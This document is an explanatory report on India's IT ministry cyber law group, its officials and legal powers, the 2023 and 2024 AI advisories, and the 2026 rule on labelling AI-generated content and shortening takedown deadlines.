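# Officials of MeitY's Cyber Law and Data Governance Group and India's AI content rules

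## The group, its legal powers and the officials who have led it

The Cyber Law and Data Governance Group is the unit of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) that administers the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) and the rules under it. The Act is the country's main internet statute. Official papers and newspapers also call the group the Cyber Laws division. India has no separate law on artificial intelligence, and the government has instead regulated deepfakes and other AI-generated content through the rules under the IT Act. This has put the group, an office of government scientists and administrators, near the centre of Indian AI policy.

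Most of the group's work has little to do with AI. It deals with the legal standing of electronic transactions and e-commerce, the prevention of computer crime and the framework for data governance. It also studies how newer technologies fit with existing law, including copyright and competition law. On 10 February 2026, the day MeitY notified its rule on labelling AI-generated content, the group also issued a memorandum on sexual images shared without the subject's consent. The memorandum followed up on MeitY's *Standard Operating Procedure to curtail dissemination of Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) content* (2026), which the ministry had asked other ministries and the state governments to publicise in November 2025.

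The Allocation of Business Rules, 1961, divide the central government's work among its ministries. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, cites them as the basis for MeitY's regulation of cyber law and administration of the IT Act. The most relevant ones here are the IT Rules, whose full name is the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021. MeitY administers only Part II of them, according to *Ministry of Electronics & IT releases FAQs to address queries* (2021), published by PIB, the government's press office. Part II covers intermediaries, which are services such as social media platforms that store or transmit other people's information. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting is responsible for online news and streaming.

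### The chain of command

Ashwini Vaishnaw, a cabinet minister, has headed MeitY since July 2021. A Minister of State, or junior minister, works under him, answers questions in Parliament and often speaks for the ministry in public. Rajeev Chandrasekhar held this junior post from July 2021 to June 2024. He released the 2021 guidance on the IT Rules, and when MeitY sent platforms an advisory on deepfakes in December 2023, The Hans India quoted him on what would happen to platforms that broke the rules. Jitin Prasada succeeded him and was still in office in July 2026, when he told the lower house of Parliament that the government was aware of AI-enabled cyber threats, according to Webindia123's *Govt steps up cybersecurity measures against AI threats, committed to safe cyberspace* (2026).

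The Secretary is the ministry's most senior civil servant and answers to the minister. S. Krishnan held the post as of 4 December 2026, according to IANS's *India must move early on physical AI, robotics to build deep-tech edge* (2026). He also does much of the ministry's public speaking. In July 2026 he suggested that existing laws had coped with the first problems of AI but that India might need a dedicated law as the risks changed (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*).

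Additional Secretaries rank below the Secretary, followed by Joint Secretaries, who supervise divisions and sign notifications in the official gazette, and then Group Coordinators, who run the divisions day to day. An official account of a blockchain competition, posted with Digital India's *Casebook on AI and Gender Empowerment Launched at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), lists the ministry's guests in that order, including two Group Coordinators. MeitY has several Group Coordinators at once, so the title alone does not identify the head of the cyber law group.

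Officials of different ranks have held the title of Group Coordinator. The head of the group is usually a "Scientist G", one of the top grades for scientists in government service. But an undated staff list in *Documents as per Chapter-II Section 4(b)*, from MeitY's predecessor, the Department of Electronics and Information Technology, shows a Joint Secretary, R.K. Sudhanshu, as Group Coordinator for "Cyber-Laws & E-Security", with two Scientists G under him. A scientist who heads the group may therefore be equal in grade to a Joint Secretary and still report to one.

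### Safe harbour and due diligence

Section 79 of the IT Act generally protects a platform from liability for unlawful content posted by its users, provided the platform meets certain conditions. Lawyers call this immunity safe harbour. Parliament added it in 2008, and the government wrote rules in 2011 and 2021 on the duties an intermediary must meet to qualify, known as due diligence. According to PRS Legislative Research's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021*, these include telling users what they may not post, running a complaints system and helping law enforcement agencies. The largest social media services must also appoint compliance staff who live in India.

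A platform that neglects these duties loses its protection from liability for its users' posts. Anyone who sues or prosecutes it over a post must still show that the post was unlawful and that the platform bears responsibility. Even so, losing this protection is a serious threat to a service with hundreds of millions of posts.

On 5 June 2021, ten days after the new duties for large platforms took effect, the Group Coordinator, Rakesh Maheshwari, sent Twitter "one last notice". He complained, according to the legal news outlet Bar and Bench, that Twitter had not disclosed its chief compliance officer, that its grievance officer and contact person were not its employees, and that the office address it had given belonged to a law firm. In the letter, whose text MeitY sent out under his name, he wrote that Twitter's exemption under section 79 would "stand withdrawn" if it did not comply at once.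 That wording probably claims too much, because section 79 sets conditions for a defence, and a court would have to decide, in an actual case, whether Twitter had met them. Earlier that week, Twitter had told the Delhi High Court that it had already appointed a grievance officer as the Rules required.

This arrangement explains why AI policy came to the group. The government can add a due diligence duty by amending the IT Rules, without a new Act of Parliament, and it did so in February 2026 when it required labels on AI-generated content. The legal objection is that such rules may go beyond the IT Act. PRS Legislative Research raised this objection to the 2021 Rules, pointing out that the Supreme Court has repeatedly held that rules cannot alter the scope of their parent Act, and that the 2021 Rules created new classes of intermediary that the Act does not mention. The Act does expressly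 let the government specify due diligence, so the question is how far that power extends. It easily covers a duty to name a complaints officer. PRS Legislative Research doubted that it covers a duty on messaging services to identify who first sent a message, which has no counterpart in the Act and looks more like a policy choice for Parliament. Litigants have challenged the 2021 Rules in several High Courts.

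PRS Legislative Research also raised the practical concern that platforms have a reason to remove more than the law requires, especially where the forbidden categories are vague. Their immunity depends on due diligence, so they risk far less by deleting a lawful post than by keeping an unlawful one.

### Takedown notices and blocking orders

The government has two main ways of getting particular content off the internet, under different sections of the IT Act. It distinguished them in an answer to Parliament on deepfakes, reproduced in Digital Terminal's *India's Cyber Defences Ready to Counter Deepfakes and Digital Threats*, but press reports often conflate them.

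A takedown notice works through safe harbour. Under section 79(3)(b), an intermediary loses its immunity if it has "actual knowledge" of unlawful content and leaves it up, and Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules defines how that knowledge arises. Until late 2025, a court order or a notification from the government or one of its agencies was enough. Since 15 November 2025, according to the compliance firm Lexplosion, it takes either a court order or a reasoned written intimation from an authorised officer. MeitY presented the change as a safeguard, and News On AIR's *MeitY Notifies IT Rules Amendment 2025 to Strengthen Intermediary Due Diligence* (2025) reported its assurance that removals would be transparent and proportionate. Written reasons do give a court something to examine later, but the officer still works for the government, and content can be removed without a judge reviewing the notice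 first.

The authorised officer need not belong to MeitY either. The group looks after the rule on takedowns, but officials across the government send the notices. On 14 November 2025, the day before the new procedure began, the labour ministry designated its own officer for notices about misinformation and misuse of its name, as described in Legality Simplified's *Government Appoints Nodal Officer to Combat Online Misinformation Related to Labour Ministry*.

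A blocking order is a direct command under section 69A of the IT Act. Its grounds are narrower than those for a takedown notice and include national security, public order and the sovereignty and integrity of India. Under a separate set of rules from 2009, a request goes to a Designated Officer, other ministries take part in considering it, and a review committee checks the result afterwards. Emergencies follow a faster procedure. A platform could in principle refuse a takedown notice and defend itself in court without immunity, but the Act obliges it to comply with a blocking order.

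Krishnan has spoken about both powers together. According to the heading of Digital India's official notice of his remarks, *Prudent and Clear Exercise of Powers with Clarity*, careful use of sections 69A and 79(3)(b) is essential for the IT Act to work.

### The succession

Maheshwari almost certainly led the group when MeitY notified the 2021 Rules on 25 February 2021. The earliest dated document with his signature as Group Coordinator is the letter to Twitter, from a little over three months later. SCC Online's *Fact-Check* recorded the letter's file number as 16(4)2020-CLeS, which also appears on the Rules. The shared number ties both documents to the same office but does not establish who led it in February.

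Maheshwari was still signing the group's papers on 27 January 2023. As Scientist G, he signed the notification of that date in which MeitY (2023) set up three Grievance Appellate Committees, which hear appeals from users unhappy with how a platform handled their complaint. On 6 February, MeitY (2023) issued a list of officials who handle complaints from the public, with Tulika Pandey, a Scientist F, as the appeals officer for cyber law, data governance and cyber security. The list does not call her Group Coordinator, so it does not establish that she led the group. Sandip Chatterjee, who later led the group, is listed under other subjects, including international cooperation and start-ups. So he took over after 6 February 2023, or at least had no visible part in cyber law before then.

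His departure is much better documented. Chatterjee retired on 30 June 2024, and MeitY designated Deepak Goel to succeed him from 1 July, according to TelecomLive's *IT ministry appoints new group coordinator of cyber laws division*. Goel came from the National Informatics Centre, which designs and builds the government's computer systems. He is the most recent Group Coordinator for cyber law named in a published source. Whether he still holds the post in late 2026 is unknown, since the notice of his appointment is more than two years old.

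The Joint Secretary is easier to trace than the Group Coordinator for the most recent period. Ajit Kumar, an Indian Administrative Service officer from the Kerala cadre, became Joint Secretary at MeitY in May 2025. On 21 October 2025 the ministry made him Designated Officer for blocking orders and named another Joint Secretary, Sushil Pal, to stand in when he is absent, according to Storyboard18's *MeitY Joint Secy Ajit Kumar appointed as Designated Officer* (2025).

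That appointment marks a change in which official holds the blocking power. In November 2021 the ministry had given the role to whoever was Group Coordinator for cyber law, on the basis that the holder ranked no lower than a Joint Secretary (MeitY, 2021). Bhuvnesh Kumar, then a Joint Secretary, signed the notification. By late 2025 blocking requests went to a Joint Secretary who was an administrator, rather than to the scientist who headed the group. The ministry's reason for the change is not on record.

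| Official | Post | Dates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakesh Maheshwari | Group Coordinator | In post on 5 June 2021; start and end unknown | Signed the letter to Twitter (June 2021) and, as Scientist G, the notification on appeal committees (January 2023) |
| Sandip Chatterjee | Group Coordinator | Start unknown; to 30 June 2024 | Press report of his retirement |
| Deepak Goel | Group Coordinator | From 1 July 2024; end, if any, unknown | Press report of his designation |
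| Bhuvnesh Kumar | Joint Secretary | In post in November 2021 | Signed the notification giving blocking requests to the Group Coordinator |
| Ajit Kumar | Joint Secretary | From May 2025 | Designated Officer from October 2025; signed the corrigenda of February 2026 |
| Sushil Pal | Joint Secretary | In post in October 2025 | Alternate Designated Officer |

### A seat on the AI advisory group

The Group Coordinator has had a part in AI policy since at least 25 September 2023, when MeitY set up an advisory group on a regulatory framework for AI in India. The founding memorandum is public because MeitY later submitted it to the Delhi High Court in *Chaitanya Rohilla versus Union of India* (2024), a case about deepfakes. The government's Principal Scientific Adviser chaired the advisory group. Its members included the MeitY Secretary (Krishnan's post), the Group Coordinator for cyber law, the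 president of the software industry association NASSCOM, the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras and a lawyer in private practice. They were to advise on regulation, draft policies and ethical guidelines, and work out how the government might test and certify AI systems.

The memorandum lists the Group Coordinator by post, not by name, and nobody has established when Chatterjee arrived, so it is uncertain who took the seat. The coordinator held one of nine seats. The convener came from MeitY's Emerging Technologies division, and the file number begins with that division's initials. When the ministry formed a smaller subcommittee in November 2023 to draft AI governance guidelines within six weeks, it reserved no place for the cyber law group. By November 2024 the subcommittee had reported to the advisory group, and the advisory group had reported to the government, which told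 the court that it was examining the result.

The memorandum of 20 November 2024 that created a committee on deepfakes has a CyberLaws file number. MeitY seems to have assigned general AI policy to Emerging Technologies and the liability of platforms for AI-generated content to the cyber law group, though each had a member on the other's committee.

### What a signature proves

The September 2023 memorandum made the Principal Scientific Adviser chair of the committee and the Secretary of the ministry a member. Medhavi Singh, an Under Secretary, signed it but did not make those appointments. Under Secretary is a fairly junior grade, and Singh wrote as someone "directed to convey the Approval of the Competent Authority", the standard formula for a decision by a superior whom the document does not name. The deepfake memorandum used the same formula, and its signatory was a Scientist B, close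 to the bottom of the scientific ladder.

A senior official's signature is hardly better evidence of who shaped a rule than a junior official's, though it is more tempting to treat it that way. On 26 February 2026 MeitY (2026) published corrigenda to the labelling rule, signed by Ajit Kumar. They corrected two places where the English text had cited India's new code of criminal procedure instead of the new penal code read together with the procedural one. Kumar's signature makes the correction official, and the file number shows that it came from the Cyber Laws division. He may well have signed the rule of 10 February too, but the corrigenda don't prove that, and a signature on the rule would not show who drafted it or who insisted on its contents. Gazette notifications are issued on behalf of "the Central Government" as a whole.

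The letter to Twitter is the closest an official comes to speaking in his own voice. Maheshwari wrote that it was "beyond belief" that the company had "doggedly refused" to give Indian users a fair way of resolving complaints. But he was a ministry scientist threatening one of the world's best-known companies during a public quarrel, so he very likely had approval from above.

Who signs these letters may soon matter more to the companies that receive them. Lawyers dispute whether the ministry's advisories are binding. In 2026 MeitY proposed a rule that would require intermediaries to comply with its advisories, guidelines and standard operating procedures, and in August an official said the ministry might notify that rule separately from its other proposals, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

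## The Digital India Act proposal and the AI advisories of 2023 and 2024

In early 2023 MeitY planned to replace the IT Act. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister, presented the outline of a Digital India Act at a public consultation in Bengaluru on 9 March, and the ministry released his slides the next day, according to Inc42's *Digital India Act* (2023). The bill stalled, and over the following year the ministry dealt with AI mostly by writing letters to platforms.

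MeitY's slides, *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), argued that the IT Act dated from a time when India had 5.5 million internet users and one type of intermediary, while 850 million Indians were now online. The new law would define "hi-risk AI systems" and regulate them through legal rules and quality testing. It would also cover the use of AI in advertising and content moderation, give users rights against automated decisions and require digital companies to assess their risks periodically. MeitY listed AI as a type of intermediary, alongside search engines and e-commerce, and proposed separate rules for each type. It did not explain what would make a system high-risk or who would test it.

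Chandrasekhar asked the audience whether intermediaries should have safe harbour at all, a question that also appeared on one of the slides. He said the protection had rested on the idea that platforms had "absolutely no power or control" over what their users posted, and he doubted that this was still true. IANS's *Centre relooks at 'safe harbour' provision for internet intermediaries in digital era* (2023) took him to mean that the government might abolish the immunity. The Hindu (2023) reported more cautiously that the government was reconsidering it, and quoted his argument that platforms had become different kinds of business that needed different guardrails. The law firm Khaitan & Co, in *The Digital India Act* (2023), expected protection to depend on continuing compliance with duties that varied by type of intermediary. Immunity already depends on due diligence, so that version would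 have changed the duties more than the principle.

Chandrasekhar fronted the consultations, but the slides listed a small team to work on the bill: the minister of state, an Additional Secretary, "GC Cyberlaw", an "ASG" (probably an Additional Solicitor General, one of the government's senior lawyers) and two outside experts. The cyber law group was therefore part of the drafting team, at least on paper. The slides give its member's post but not a name, so it may have been Rakesh Maheshwari or Sandip Chatterjee.

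In March Chandrasekhar declined to say when a bill would reach Parliament. At a later meeting, which Meta and other large technology firms attended, he promised that a draft would be released in June, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Digital India Act's draft bill to be released in June'*. According to an undated notice on the website of Digital India, the government's digital programme, he said that the draft "is ready, will be out soon". There is no sign that MeitY ever published it. The Act was still stalled in December 2025, according to Singh (2025) in *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled*.

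By 2026 ministers and officials were talking about a law on AI instead. S. Krishnan, the ministry's Secretary, had said in December 2025 that existing laws were enough. In July 2026 he raised the idea of a dedicated law but would not predict when it might appear, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister, had said in June that India might need a new legal framework because the IT Act predates modern AI (Rediff's *India May Need New Legal Framework For AI, Says Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026)). A columnist in IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) guessed that the government might fold an AI law into its long-running revision of the IT Act.

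IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported that in October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, focused on safety and deepfakes. The paper was still not out on 6 December. MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

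### The deepfake letters of 2023

The government warned platforms about deepfakes in February 2023, before the Bengaluru meeting, and again on 7 November, according to Outlook Business' *Centre sends out advisory to social media intermediaries over deepfakes*. A fake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna prompted the November letter. MeitY told the largest social media services to make reasonable efforts to identify misinformation and deepfakes, to stop users from posting them and to act on them within the time limits in the IT Rules (FinTech BizNews' *Govt's advisory to social media intermediaries to remove deepfakes* (2023)). It also reminded them of section 66D of the IT Act, under which cheating by impersonation using a computer carries a sentence of up to three years in prison.

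Press reports disagreed about the deadline for removal. PTI's *Govt asks social media firms to identify, remove misinformation, deepfakes* (2023) gave 36 hours, and Film Information's *Govt. Orders Removal of Deepfakes Within 24 Hours of Complaint* (2023) gave 24. Both limits existed in the Rules at the time. MeitY explained in a written answer to Parliament, *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024), that platforms had 36 hours to act on a court order or government notice, and 24 hours to act when someone complained of appearing in a nude, sexual or "artificially morphed" image. But the answer also listed complaints from impersonated people under the 36-hour limit. A deepfake victim's complaint could therefore fall under both deadlines, and it would have been safer for a platform to follow the shorter one.

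Vaishnaw announced in November that the government would write regulations specifically on deepfakes. On 26 December the government sent another advisory, this time to all intermediaries. According to JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023), the government said it would amend the Rules "if and when required", and the ministry did not release the full letter.

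Much of what the letter required was disclosed in Parliament. MeitY's *Regulating AI and Deepfakes* (2024) lists nine points. Only one mentions deepfakes, which intermediaries should identify and remove along with other misinformation and impersonation. Intermediaries also had to keep users from posting the eleven kinds of material banned by Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules. They had to explain the ban at registration and at every login, warn of the criminal penalties, state in their terms of service that they must report violations to the police, and make violations easy to report. The remaining points covered obeying the Grievance Appellate Committees, refusing advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps, and the loss of safe harbour for intermediaries that did not comply.

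Chandrasekhar said the letter contained "agreed to" procedures from a month of meetings with the platforms, as quoted in FinTech BizNews' *Comply With IT Rules, Intermediaries Advised* (2023). The claim was useful because a company that had agreed to a procedure would find it awkward to challenge in court. The ministry also maintained that it was only asking for compliance with existing rules, which was mostly true, but a notice at every login went well beyond what they required. Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, notes that the Rules oblige a platform to remind users of the consequences of a violation at least once a year.

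### The letter of 1 March 2024

The next advisory followed a dispute with Google. In late February 2024 a user of its chatbot Gemini posted the chatbot's answer to whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini had replied that he had pursued policies that some experts characterised as fascist. Chandrasekhar wrote on X that the answer violated Rule 3(1)(b) and several provisions of criminal law. Google said that it had worked to fix the problem and that Gemini might not always be reliable on political topics. Chandrasekhar replied that being unreliable did not exempt a company from the law.

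About a week later, MeitY told companies to get permission before offering "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. The letter does not mention Gemini, so the only evidence of a connection is the timing and the word "unreliable", but coincidence seems unlikely. A general election was also weeks away, and BTG Advaya's *India's IT Ministry Issues 'Advisory' On AI Products* (2024) suggests the letter may have been a rather ineffective attempt to police election deepfakes.

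Chatterjee signed the letter, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), as "Scientist G and Group Coordinator (Cyber Law)". The letter circulates online as an unofficial transcript. There is good reason to trust the transcript because its file number matches the one Tripathy cites, and BTG Advaya quotes the permission clause in almost the same words. Chatterjee's name and grade also appear on an official notification in the Gazette of India, *Information Technology (Procedure and Safeguards for Interception, Monitoring and Decryption of Information)* (2024).

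The first clause required intermediaries and "platforms" to ensure that AI on their services did not let users share content banned by Rule 3(1)(b) or otherwise break the IT Act. This largely extended an existing duty to AI.

Under the second, their services could not "permit any bias or discrimination" or threaten the integrity of elections. MeitY defined neither bias nor discrimination, and no company could have shown that its services were free of any bias. Tripathy points out that bias can enter a system at any stage from design to deployment, and that many Indian languages give nouns a gender, so a bias check designed for English may not work for them.

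The third clause caused the uproar. It required anyone offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, software or algorithms to users on the "Indian Internet" to have the "explicit permission of the Government of India" and to label the output as possibly unreliable. The ministry suggested using a consent pop-up to tell users about the unreliability. The fourth clause, which was routine, required services to tell users, including through their terms of service, that they could lose their accounts or be punished for dealing in unlawful content.

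A separate paragraph covered synthetic text, audio and video that could be used as misinformation or a deepfake. Intermediaries whose tools made such material were to label it or embed permanent identifying metadata in the file. The label or metadata had to make it possible to identify the service used, or the user and the "creator or first originator". The letter ended with a warning of prosecution and a request that all intermediaries comply immediately and report to the ministry within 15 days.

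### Two weeks of objections

Nachiappan reports in *India's Nimble AI Approach* that start-ups warned the permission requirement could put them out of business before they had a product, and would favour large firms that could afford the paperwork. Lawyers asked what counted as an under-tested model. Tripathy observed that India had no testing standard, certification scheme or recognised laboratory for AI, and that the ministry had not explained how to apply for permission or what to submit. Even the most widely used AI tools were constantly changing and made errors. The government had referred the question of testing to its AI advisory group only months earlier, and had not settled on a test when it demanded permission for untested models.

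Chandrasekhar responded on X that the advisory applied to "significant" and large platforms, not to start-ups. He also defended the permission process, together with labels and consent, as an insurance policy for platforms that consumers might otherwise sue. But the letter was addressed to "all intermediaries or platforms", and a minister's post does not amend an official letter. IAPP noted that this discrepancy raised further questions about whom the advisory covered.

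On 4 March Vaishnaw narrowed the scope further, to significant social media intermediaries, and said that the advisory was not binding, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024). Under the IT Rules, a significant social media intermediary has at least five million registered users in India and exists mainly or solely to let users interact with one another. Read literally, Vaishnaw's clarification would have excluded chatbots such as Gemini, the product that had started the argument.

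On 15 March, a day before the companies' reports were due, MeitY withdrew the letter and issued another. Law firms describe the same main changes in the new text.

| Subject | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Under-tested or unreliable models | Government permission required | Permission dropped |
| Report to the ministry | Within 15 days | Dropped |
| Warning that output may be unreliable | Label required; consent pop-up suggested | Kept; pop-up or an equivalent |
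| Unlawful content | Content that breaches Rule 3(1)(b) or the IT Act | Extended to other laws in force |
| Bias, discrimination and elections | Forbidden to permit bias or threaten elections | Kept |
| Telling users about penalties | Required | Kept |
| Synthetic content | Label or permanent metadata | Kept; must also help identify who altered the content |
| Who must comply | All intermediaries and platforms | The same; no written exemption for start-ups |
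| When | Immediately | Immediately |

The second letter was in some respects broader than the first. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* lists the extension to all intermediaries among the changes, but the first letter had also gone to all of them, so this was a change only from the ministers' clarifications. MeitY did not write the promised exemption for start-ups into the second letter.

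Nachiappan took the reversal as proof of a nimble government that lets companies innovate and steps in when problems arise. The reversal did remove the worst obstacle quickly, but a less flattering reading is that the ministry could have discovered the same objections by showing a draft to a few start-ups first.

### Could an advisory create duties?

Most lawyers who examined the letters doubted that they were binding. AZB & Partners reasoned that MeitY had not issued the revised advisory under any applicable provision of the IT Act and had worded it as recommendations. BTG Advaya made a similar point about the first advisory, which was neither a notification nor a direction under the Act. The ministry's position is clear from the title of a notice on the website of its Digital India programme, *Government has issued multiple advisories emphasizing the observance of due diligence obligations*.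 On this view, the letters added no new obligations, and a platform that ignored them risked its immunity because it was breaking the Rules.

Two official statements from early 2024 seem to conflict. In February Chandrasekhar told Parliament that an intermediary that failed to comply would "automatically" lose its safe harbour, and a month later Vaishnaw called an advisory non-binding. Both can be right if the penalty attaches to the underlying Rule and the advisory merely describes it. Tripathy similarly concluded that the second March advisory might not bind anyone by itself, but that ignoring it could still mean breaching the Rules.

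The permission clause fails this test because it restates no existing duty. Rule 3(1)(b) is about what users post. It does not require a company to test its software, let alone ask the government before releasing it. Tripathy called the clause arguably an overreach, an attempt to license AI without any power under the Act to do so. A company that launched a chatbot without permission would have gone against the advisory, but that alone would not have broken the law.

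Section 79 makes immunity depend on following guidelines the government prescribes, and this would have been the ministry's best reply. But the Act requires the government to prescribe guidelines by making rules, which it must publish in the gazette and lay before Parliament. A letter from a Group Coordinator does not meet that requirement, however senior the people who approved it.

The revised advisory still went beyond the Rules in some respects. The Rules at the time contained no general ban on biased software. They required only significant social media intermediaries to identify the first originator of a message, and only in serious matters such as national security, public order and sexual offences. The advisory's metadata clause extended a version of that duty to any intermediary whose tools could produce misinformation. MeitY amended the Rules in 2026 to create an enforceable labelling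 duty.

Companies still had reason to comply. AZB & Partners considered the revised advisory non-binding but told intermediaries that its requirements remained "of interest". Tripathy advised all intermediaries to heed it until the ministry clarified its scope, and expected platforms to pass the burden on to AI developers outside the Rules by demanding warranties, audits and indemnities in their contracts. For a company with a large business in India, a dispute with the ministry could be more expensive than labelling content, however a court might eventually rule on the advisory.

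## The rule on labelling AI-generated content

India has had an enforceable duty to label AI-generated content since February 2026. MeitY had been discussing one since at least December 2024, in a committee it set up during a Delhi High Court case. The three petitioners in that case had asked the court for more than advisories. Chaitanya Rohilla, a lawyer, and Rajat Sharma, a journalist, wanted the government to regulate deepfakes and block the websites and apps that make them. Kanchan Nagar, a model, wanted protection for artists and models whose faces and work others exploit commercially, according to ThePrint's *AI-driven scams & deepfakes targeting women on the rise* (2025).

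On 21 November 2024, the day after MeitY formed the committee, the court instructed it to study foreign rules, including the European Union's, and to hear from platforms, telecom companies, victims and the websites that supply deepfakes. The court gave the committee three months. By 24 March 2025 the committee had met twice, and the court granted the ministry's lawyer's request for three more months, according to The Week's *Deepfakes Delhi HC grants panel 3 months for comprehensive report* (2025).

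The status report MeitY filed that day listed mandatory labelling among the committee's areas of focus, along with watermarks, detection tools and guidelines on consent. MeitY also admitted that deepfakes had "no fixed definition" and that fake audio was hard to detect. Meta had warned at the committee's January meeting that sophisticated users could easily remove watermarks and labels. The ministry therefore knew the main technical weaknesses of labelling seven months before it published a draft.

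### The draft of October 2025

On 22 October 2025, MeitY published its draft on AI-generated content and, separately, notified a change to the procedure for takedown notices. Both were called the "Amendment Rules, 2025", but only the takedown change became law that autumn.

MeitY's draft *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* defined synthetically generated information as information made or altered by computer so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". The definition covered text as well as pictures and sound, so an AI-written news story might have needed a label. The label had to cover at least 10 per cent of an image's surface or, for audio, the first 10 per cent of its length. A full-width banner on a high-definition video would have been 108 pixels high, and the disclosure on an hour-long podcast could have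 lasted six minutes.

An AI tool could use metadata instead of a label, but the metadata had to be "visibly displayed". This requirement was odd because metadata is information stored inside a file, where viewers don't normally see it.

MeitY ran the consultation itself. It first asked for comments by 6 November, 15 days after publication, and then extended the deadline to 13 November. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2025), which helps people use video to document abuses, sent its submission on 6 November. NASSCOM objected that the draft was too broad, hard to implement and a risk to innovation. The file number and signature are blank in the published draft, so it does not identify the official responsible.

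### What changed in the final text

MeitY notified the final rule on 10 February 2026 as G.S.R. 120(E), and it took effect ten days later. Joint Secretary Ajit Kumar signed it, according to Bizz Buzz's *Centre notifies new IT rules to regulate AI generated content*. JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026) compares the final rule with the draft.

| Subject | Draft, October 2025 | Final rule, February 2026 |
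|---|---|---|
| What counts | Any information that reasonably appears authentic | Only realistic audio, images and video of people or events |
| Exclusions | None | Routine editing, good-faith documents and teaching material, accessibility work |
| Label | At least 10 per cent of the image or of the audio's length | "Prominent" and easily noticed; spoken notice at the start of audio |
| Metadata | An alternative to the label | Required as well as the label, where technically feasible |
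| Users' declarations | Large platforms must ask for them and verify them | The same |
| Unlawful synthetic content | No separate duty to prevent it | Technical measures required to prevent it |
| Time limits | Unchanged | Much shorter |

The final definition covers content that appears real and depicts a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to find indistinguishable from a real one. A cloned voice or a convincing photograph of someone at an event that never happened meets this definition, but a cartoon does not. The ministry's answers to common questions, reproduced in MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, also exclude cropping, subtitles and the blurring of faces or number plates. AI-generated text mostly falls outside the rule, though JSA notes that it may count if it produces a false document.

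These changes addressed much of the industry's criticism. The numerical requirement for labels was easy to check but clumsy. Requiring a "prominent" label instead gives designers more freedom but leaves some uncertainty about what officials will accept. In April 2026 MeitY proposed tightening the standard again by requiring a continuous label.

The metadata must include a unique identifier for the computer resource that made or altered the content. This requirement is less intrusive than the label clause of the March 2024 advisories, which also covered identifying the user. An investigator can use the identifier to trace the tool, but the tool's operator may not know who used it.

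In the same set of answers, MeitY argued that realistic synthetic media had made impersonation, fraud, sexual abuse and misinformation easier, but also had legitimate uses that the ministry did not want to prevent. This explains the labels and the exclusions, but not why the ministry left the shorter time limits out of the draft, where platforms could have commented on them.

### One video, from creation to removal

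Suppose someone asks an online AI service for a realistic video of a chief minister announcing that an election has been postponed. The service must already have warned its users about the penalties for misuse. It must also take reasonable technical measures to stop them from making unlawful content, which includes false depictions of a person's words or conduct that are likely to deceive. It should therefore refuse the request rather than label the video, because a label would not make the video lawful.

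If the chief minister's staff generate a realistic video greeting with her consent, the video is lawful but still needs a label and metadata. The service must not offer a button that removes them. A labelled parody is harder to classify, because a prominent label may make the video unlikely to deceive anyone.

Now suppose the maker of the false announcement uses a home computer program that adds no label, and uploads the video to a large social media platform. Before publishing the video, the platform must ask the uploader whether it is synthetic. The uploader says no. The platform must then check that answer by reasonable technical means, such as looking for metadata or running detection software, and label the video if the check shows it is synthetic. If the check misses it, the video appears without a label. The platform does not automatically lose its safe harbour for an honest mistake,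 but it fails in its due diligence if it knowingly permits or promotes such a video, or fails to act on it.

Once the video is public, the chief minister can complain that it impersonates her, and the platform then has two hours to remove it. JSA says the two-hour limit applies to requests from law enforcement, but Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, on a government information portal, applies it to complaints about nudity, sexual acts, impersonation and morphed images. An ordinary viewer who reports the video as unlawful would get an answer within 36 hours.

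The authorities can also act without waiting for her complaint. In MeitY's example, a platform that receives a notice about a deceptive video at 11 am must obey it by 2 pm. After removing the video, the platform may suspend the uploader's account, but it must preserve logs and other evidence. It must also disclose the uploader's identity to the chief minister if the law requires it. Appeals go to a Grievance Appellate Committee.

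| What the platform receives | Old limit | Limit since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court order or government takedown notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity, sexual acts, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Other complaint asking for removal of content banned by Rule 3(1)(b) | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| General complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

These limits apply to all content, whether or not AI produced it, as LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) points out. So the amendment, which MeitY presented mainly as a response to deepfakes, also shortened the time for dealing with ordinary photographs and written posts.

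Some newspapers later got the status of the rule wrong. On 6 August 2026, The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) described the three-hour limit and the labels as draft proposals open for public consultation, although the rule had been in force for more than five months. That day Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, told the lower house of Parliament that platforms were "now required" to act within three hours, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

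### Takedown notices and the Sahyog portal

Who may send a notice matters more now that platforms have only three hours to act on it. The October 2025 change to Rule 3(1)(d) required officers to give written reasons and set minimum ranks, normally Joint Secretary for civil servants and Deputy Inspector General for the police. Three months after these safeguards took effect, the ministry cut the time a platform has to examine an officer's reasons from 36 hours to three.

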